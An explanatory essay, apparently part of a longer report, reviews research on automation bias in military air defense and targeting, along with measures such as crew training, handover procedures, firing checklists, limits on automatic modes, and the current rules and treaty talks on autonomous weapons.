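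More people review a target list than an air-defense engagement, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. These extra reviews add less protection if everyone relies on the same database entry, because the reviews are then not independent. The crew that launches the missile probably has little chance to catch an error in that entry, because it receives only coordinates, while an air-defense operator can at least see whether an aircraft is climbing.

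The aircraft experiments are much more like judging live tracks than reviewing target lists, because participants had a picture, a few seconds and one piece of advice. A cadet who resists a wrong recommendation in that setting has shown that he can trust what he sees over the advice. Planners with a list of 1,000 targets need a different habit of looking for evidence they haven't been given.

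## What reduces these errors?

Armed forces can try to teach people to look for missing evidence, or write procedures that require them to. They can also add people, reduce the workload or restrict what the automation may do alone. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from simulators, and each measure takes time or staff or reduces readiness to fire.

### Warnings and practice failures

The simplest kind of training is a warning about automation bias. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave some students this training before a simulated flight. It reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that wrong advice appears on the screen, which can remind a person to check it, whereas nothing appears when the automation misses a fault. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the test with professional aircrews in *Aircrews and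 Automation Bias* (2001). Neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had any effect.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from such results that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The West Point results seem to contradict this conclusion, since the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians did.

The cockpit experiments compared people who took a short course with people who did not, so they provide good evidence about short courses but little about years of military education. The cadet study could not separate the effect of education from that of the cadets' other advantages, and it tested only commission errors, which a short course had already reduced among students. The claim that training "cannot prevent" these errors is therefore too strong, but the cadet results give no reason to think that a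 lecture will help a crew notice what the software missed.

Practice with an aid that fails has better support. In their 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants see the aid give wrong diagnoses during training and only told the others that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

Crews can also learn the wrong lesson from simulated failures. If the aid fails every five minutes in training but once a month at sea, a crew may learn to reject correct identifications. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) also warn in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that once instructors add the 2003 incidents to the course, crews may memorize them as one more drill and be just as surprised by the next fault.

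One proposal is to teach crews how reliable the automation is, why it fails and in which situations. A Patriot crew might then trust the software's ballistic-missile tracks more than its anti-radiation-missile tracks. This training depends on developers testing the system until it fails and being honest about the results. Hawley and colleagues were not sure that even well-prepared operators could adjust their trust so finely.

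### Training for stress and teamwork

The Navy's TADMUS program also produced training methods, including stress exposure training. Trainees learn how stress affects people and how to cope with it, then practice under gradually increasing pressure. In *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) combined 37 studies of a closely related method, with 1,837 participants in total, and found that the training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. However, a calmer operator will not necessarily doubt a wrong label, and most of those studies did not involve identifying aircraft.

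In guided team self-correction, a crew reviews its own exercise, guided by an instructor. Crew members discuss whether they passed on information, backed one another up and spoke clearly, instead of hearing the instructor retell events in order. *Guided Team Self-Correction* (Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 2008) compared the two kinds of review and found that Navy teams using the guided method understood teamwork more accurately and performed better. The guided method needs little equipment, but it requires a skilled instructor and a senior officer who will listen to criticism from a junior sailor.

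Adaptive coordination training teaches teams to change how they communicate when they get busy. Members learn to send information before anyone asks for it, and leaders give short, regular summaries of the situation. In *Adaptive Team Coordination*, Entin and Serfaty (1999) found that teams of military officers performed better after this training than before it, and better than teams that did not receive it.

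Crews save time when each person can predict what the others need and volunteers it. This is risky if they all hold the same false belief. Someone on the Gettysburg who thought every jet had landed would have had no reason to volunteer a list of aircraft still in the air. A leader's summary can help if it includes what the crew has assumed as well as what it knows.

Together, these results support training crews as teams. According to Hawley and colleagues, this was also one of the Navy's main conclusions after a decade of research. The studies scored performance in whole scenarios, so they did not measure how many mistaken shots the training would prevent.

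### Eight months or thirty-one

Hawley and colleagues thought that US Patriot crews had too little time to learn. They compared the crews' training time with that of Israeli Patriot officers and Federal Aviation Administration controllers, who direct airliners between airports.

| Job | Time before a person can qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
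| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

The Israeli total includes service in a unit and general officer training, so the gap in Patriot instruction is smaller than it looks. But more than half of the American enlisted operator's 19-week course covered maintenance. An Israeli officer also spends a year in a junior post, outside the crews that answer real alerts, and anyone who fails a periodic test comes off alert duty automatically.

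The researchers cite an estimate that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. Eight months at the same pace would give about 1,700 hours. The researchers do not compare how often American and Israeli crews misidentified aircraft, so the table shows a difference in preparation but not its effect on safety.

More hours of training will not help much if trainees use them badly. Much of the unit training that Hawley's team saw was free play, in which soldiers ran scenarios with little supervision or feedback. The team favored deliberate practice, in which an expert watches closely, explains each mistake and has the trainee try again. The team also asked whether beginners should first learn on less automated equipment, because they get few chances to learn identification when software does it for them.

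Hawley's team tried deliberate practice with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Hawley called the results positive in the Armed Forces Journal but gave no scores. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Frequent job changes were another obstacle. If an operator takes two years to train and the Army moves him after three, the Army gets one year of skilled work from him.

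### Accountability for accuracy

People who expect to explain a decision may check it more carefully. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with students. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

Such instructions did not help the airline pilots in the 1998 study, perhaps because pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may just be more likely to say they feel accountable.

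Errors also depend on what crews are held accountable for. Operators have a reason to skip checks if their commander praises only fast reactions, and to let missiles through if only friendly fire is punished. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, found that people think more carefully when they must justify their decision process to an audience whose views they do not know in advance. For a combat crew, this would mean reviewing the evidence it consulted, including in engagements that turned out well. If only disasters are reviewed, as in the reprimand of the Patriot tactical director, crews learn what the previous board disliked.

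### Why a second person may not help

Adding a second person to check the screen is poorly supported as a safeguard. It made no significant difference in Skitka's follow-up with students, and professional aircrews showed the same bias as single pilots.

A second person who checks an identification usually sees the same display and has the same expectations as the first. Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a similar failure that didn't involve automated identification in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). During a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine gunners confirmed it, and he authorized them to fire. They hit two Rangers. The snipers and gunners could confirm that people were there, but apparently not whose side they were on.

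A second crew member is more useful with a separate source of information and a different job. One sailor might watch the radar track while another talks only to the controllers of friendly and civilian aircraft. This requires an extra trained person on every watch, and it fails when a busy commander gives that person another task.

### Passing on faults and stopping a shot

The Gettysburg's new watch did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. A written handover could require the outgoing watch to list every faulty sensor and describe how the fault appears on the screen. For example, "some friendly jets will show no reply" is more useful than "IFF degraded."

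The best data on handovers come from hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports the effects of a standard handover program that included training and a written summary. Across 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and handovers took about as long as before. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the program began, so other improvements may have contributed. A handover also cannot pass on a fault that nobody has noticed, so the new watch should query an aircraft it knows to be friendly and check whether the reply appears.

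Crews also need a fast way to stop an engagement, which the Gettysburg's strike group did not have. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a similar safeguard on aircraft carriers, where even the most junior sailor on the flight deck may suspend landings if they see a danger.

An air-defense crew could adopt a version of this rule in which anyone could call a hold on the next launch and one named officer would have to confirm or cancel the hold within seconds. A needless hold is more dangerous here than on a flight deck, where a jet can usually circle, because an incoming missile keeps approaching during the delay. The crew would therefore have to practice canceling holds as often as calling them.

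### A checklist for one unknown contact

The measures so far do not cover what a crew should do in the last half-minute before it fires. The following list is an illustration, and its times are estimates that a crew would have to replace with times from its own exercises.

| Item | Error it could catch | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| State the latest moment at which the ship can still defend itself | Firing early when there is time to learn more | 4 |
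| Ask the controllers of friendly and civilian traffic what is at that position | Mistaking a late airliner or a returning jet for an attacker | 15 |
| Read out the track number and position, and have a second person confirm them | Discussing two different aircraft as if they were one | 4 |
| Read speed and change in altitude from the console | Acting on a false report of a dive | 5 |
| State who or what assigned the label, and on what evidence | Treating a repeated guess as a new fact | 5 |
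| State when IFF last worked on a known friendly aircraft | Treating silence from broken equipment as a sign of attack | 5 |
| Ask whether anyone objects | A sailor with contrary evidence staying silent | 4 |

One person would need 42 seconds to work through the list, or 27 if somebody else called the controllers while the crew did the next four items. Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds, so the faster version would have used an eighth of his time. In the earlier example of the sea-skimming missile, the crew had to decide within 44 seconds of detection, so the faster version would leave 17 seconds for everything else.

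The checklist would not have caught every error. Neither the Vincennes nor the battery that shot down the Tornado had a direct line to the people who could have answered the second item, and without that radio link the item only uses up time.

There is good evidence that checklists help people remember steps in an emergency. Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) ran 106 simulated operating-room crises with 17 teams for *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*. Teams missed 6 percent of the critical steps with a checklist and 23 percent without one. TADMUS officers made most of their errors by forgetting required actions, so checklists seem likely to help them in a similar way.

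Results in routine use have been less impressive. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found that deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent after 101 hospitals adopted a surgical checklist, a difference too small to rule out chance. Hospitals can adopt a form without changing what people do. A combat crew could likewise recite all seven items without looking at the console, which would be another of the rote drills that the Army's investigators criticized. Trainers can test for this by giving crews contacts for which one of the answers should stop the launch.

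### Limits on automatic modes

Commanders can also prevent the software from firing without consent, as they did with Patriot's Weapon Safe control and the Air Force's 2003 restriction. Both limits can leave a battery defenseless if too many missiles arrive at once.

Suppose a crew has a total of 60 seconds to approve launches against eight incoming ballistic missiles. At 10 seconds per approval, one person can approve six. With the full 27-second checklist, the crew could approve two. Hawley, who has criticized Patriot's automatic mode for decades, accepts that it is needed in such an attack, when operators who trust the software too little could be overwhelmed.

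A better limit would depend on what the contact is doing. Software could fire on its own at an object flying faster and higher than any aircraft can, while an operator would have to approve firing at anything that might be an aircraft. This would have left the decision about the Tornado to a person, though that crew did want to fire. It would not have stopped the shot at the false ballistic missile, because the crew would have needed a second sensor to detect that error.

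Alerts that tell people to supervise are a weaker control, because they give people nothing to do and people can learn to dismiss them. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled two million cars whose drivers could misuse Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of its Autopilot software. A software update added more prominent alerts and a lockout for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues report that users could ignore the instructions and some of the safety features, and that the safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

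### Reducing the workload

Checking takes time, so crews can do it only if contacts are fewer or arrive more slowly. The table compares several ways to shorten the wait in the earlier queue example, where each assessment takes an average of 8 seconds.

| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One operator, six contacts a minute | 32 seconds |
| Software filters out two of the six | 9 seconds |
| Two operators, each with half the contacts | 5 seconds |
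| Two operators who share one queue | 1.5 seconds |
| The same, if sharing adds 2 seconds to each assessment | 3 seconds |

A shared queue works best because neither operator sits idle while contacts wait for the other. The operators must agree on who has taken which contact, but the last row suggests that this would take less time than the shared queue saves. A short average wait does not make up for a contact that neither operator takes because each assumes the other has it.

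The filter needs no extra person, but it hides 120 contacts an hour. If it wrongly hides one in 1,000, a crew will miss a contact that matters about once every eight hours. Klein, whom Hawley and colleagues cite, argues that software that screens information can also keep experts from finding the cues they need and beginners from ever learning them.

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to the situation. It can take over tasks when a crew is busy and return some when the crew is idle. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested the effect of returning a task in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. They had some participants monitor the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session. When the automation took over again, these participants noticed more of its failures than those who had used it throughout.

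On a warship, sailors could label tracks by hand for part of each quiet watch. This takes little effort when there are few contacts and would also maintain their skills. Handing tasks to the machine in a crisis is riskier. An operator who does not notice the handover may think the software is identifying tracks when it needs his input. The Patriot director whose order led to the F/A-18 launch made this kind of mistake. A crew that controls the handover will be less surprised by it, but must remember to make the change when the crew is busiest.

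Commanders can also limit the pace of decisions. A strike group can't control when enemy missiles arrive, but it could schedule its own jets to return in small groups along an agreed route. The jets would burn more fuel, and an enemy might learn the route.

A limit is even simpler for a target list. If the staff cannot check every target before the first day, the commander can add people, start checking earlier or shorten the list.

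### What the rules require

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also calls for realistic testing, training, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. It does not require a person to approve each shot. Human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, such as Aegis and Patriot, are exempt from the senior review that some other autonomous weapons need.

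The directive covers weapons, so much less of it applies to software such as Maven that only proposes targets. Outside the directive, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in choosing targets, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, calls for governments to train the people who use or approve military AI well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias." More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but it is not legally binding. It also relies on training, which has a mixed record against this bias, and sets no standard for how well the training must work.

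Binding rules on autonomous weapons are still some way off, though countries have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms. A group of government experts drew up "elements for an instrument" before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged governments to use these elements to negotiate a treaty within a year.

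About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, the Greek news site InfoCom reported. Decisions under the convention need the consent of all 128 parties. On 21 November, the parties agreed to keep working on a possible instrument until 2028 without promising that it would be binding, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The talks therefore created no new legal duty for crews or commanders.

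Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover most of the errors in air defense. Human Rights Watch defines these weapons as ones that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. People decided to fire on Flight 655, the Tornado and the Gettysburg's own jets, and people approved the list that included the school in Minab.

### Is approval the same as control?

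In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators that spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Both statements can be true, because a person who approves a target without the time or evidence to reject it has legally made the decision but is in practice following the software's output.

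Hawley makes the same complaint about an older Pentagon requirement for "positive human control." He writes that nobody defined it clearly and that officials treated it as met if somebody was sitting at the console. In their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, under which a decision to fire or hold fire must come from conscious reasoning and not from simply accepting the system's recommendation.

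Supporters of faster decisions reply that delay kills people too. Thirty-seven sailors died on the Stark after its crew held fire. Commanders who observe, decide and act faster than the enemy have an advantage, and a side that checks every target for half an hour may lose soldiers to targets it has not yet checked. This argument is strongest when a missile is already in flight. It is weak for a building on a target list, unless the enemy is about to use the building. It is also weak whenever a few more seconds would bring new evidence. Waiting 15 seconds for a controller's answer may save an airliner, though spending that time looking at the same label would only add risk.

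Ramos wants AI to inform commanders and point out contradictions but leave the lethal decision to them. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitude or the open ocean, but much of air defense takes place in crowded areas. In 1988 the Gulf had airliners, fighters and gunboats in the same small area, and in 2003 the Patriot batteries sat beneath their own side's flight routes.

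Armed forces could settle part of this argument by measuring how much control crews have. Airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A military could do the same with false tracks in a simulator, or on consoles disconnected from live launchers, and record how many each crew rejects and how many real attackers it lets through. Twenty false tracks would be enough to tell a crew that rejects 80 percent from one that rejects 10 percent, but far too few to tell 80 percent from 70. Crews would also know that no one could die, so they might check more or less carefully than they would at sea.
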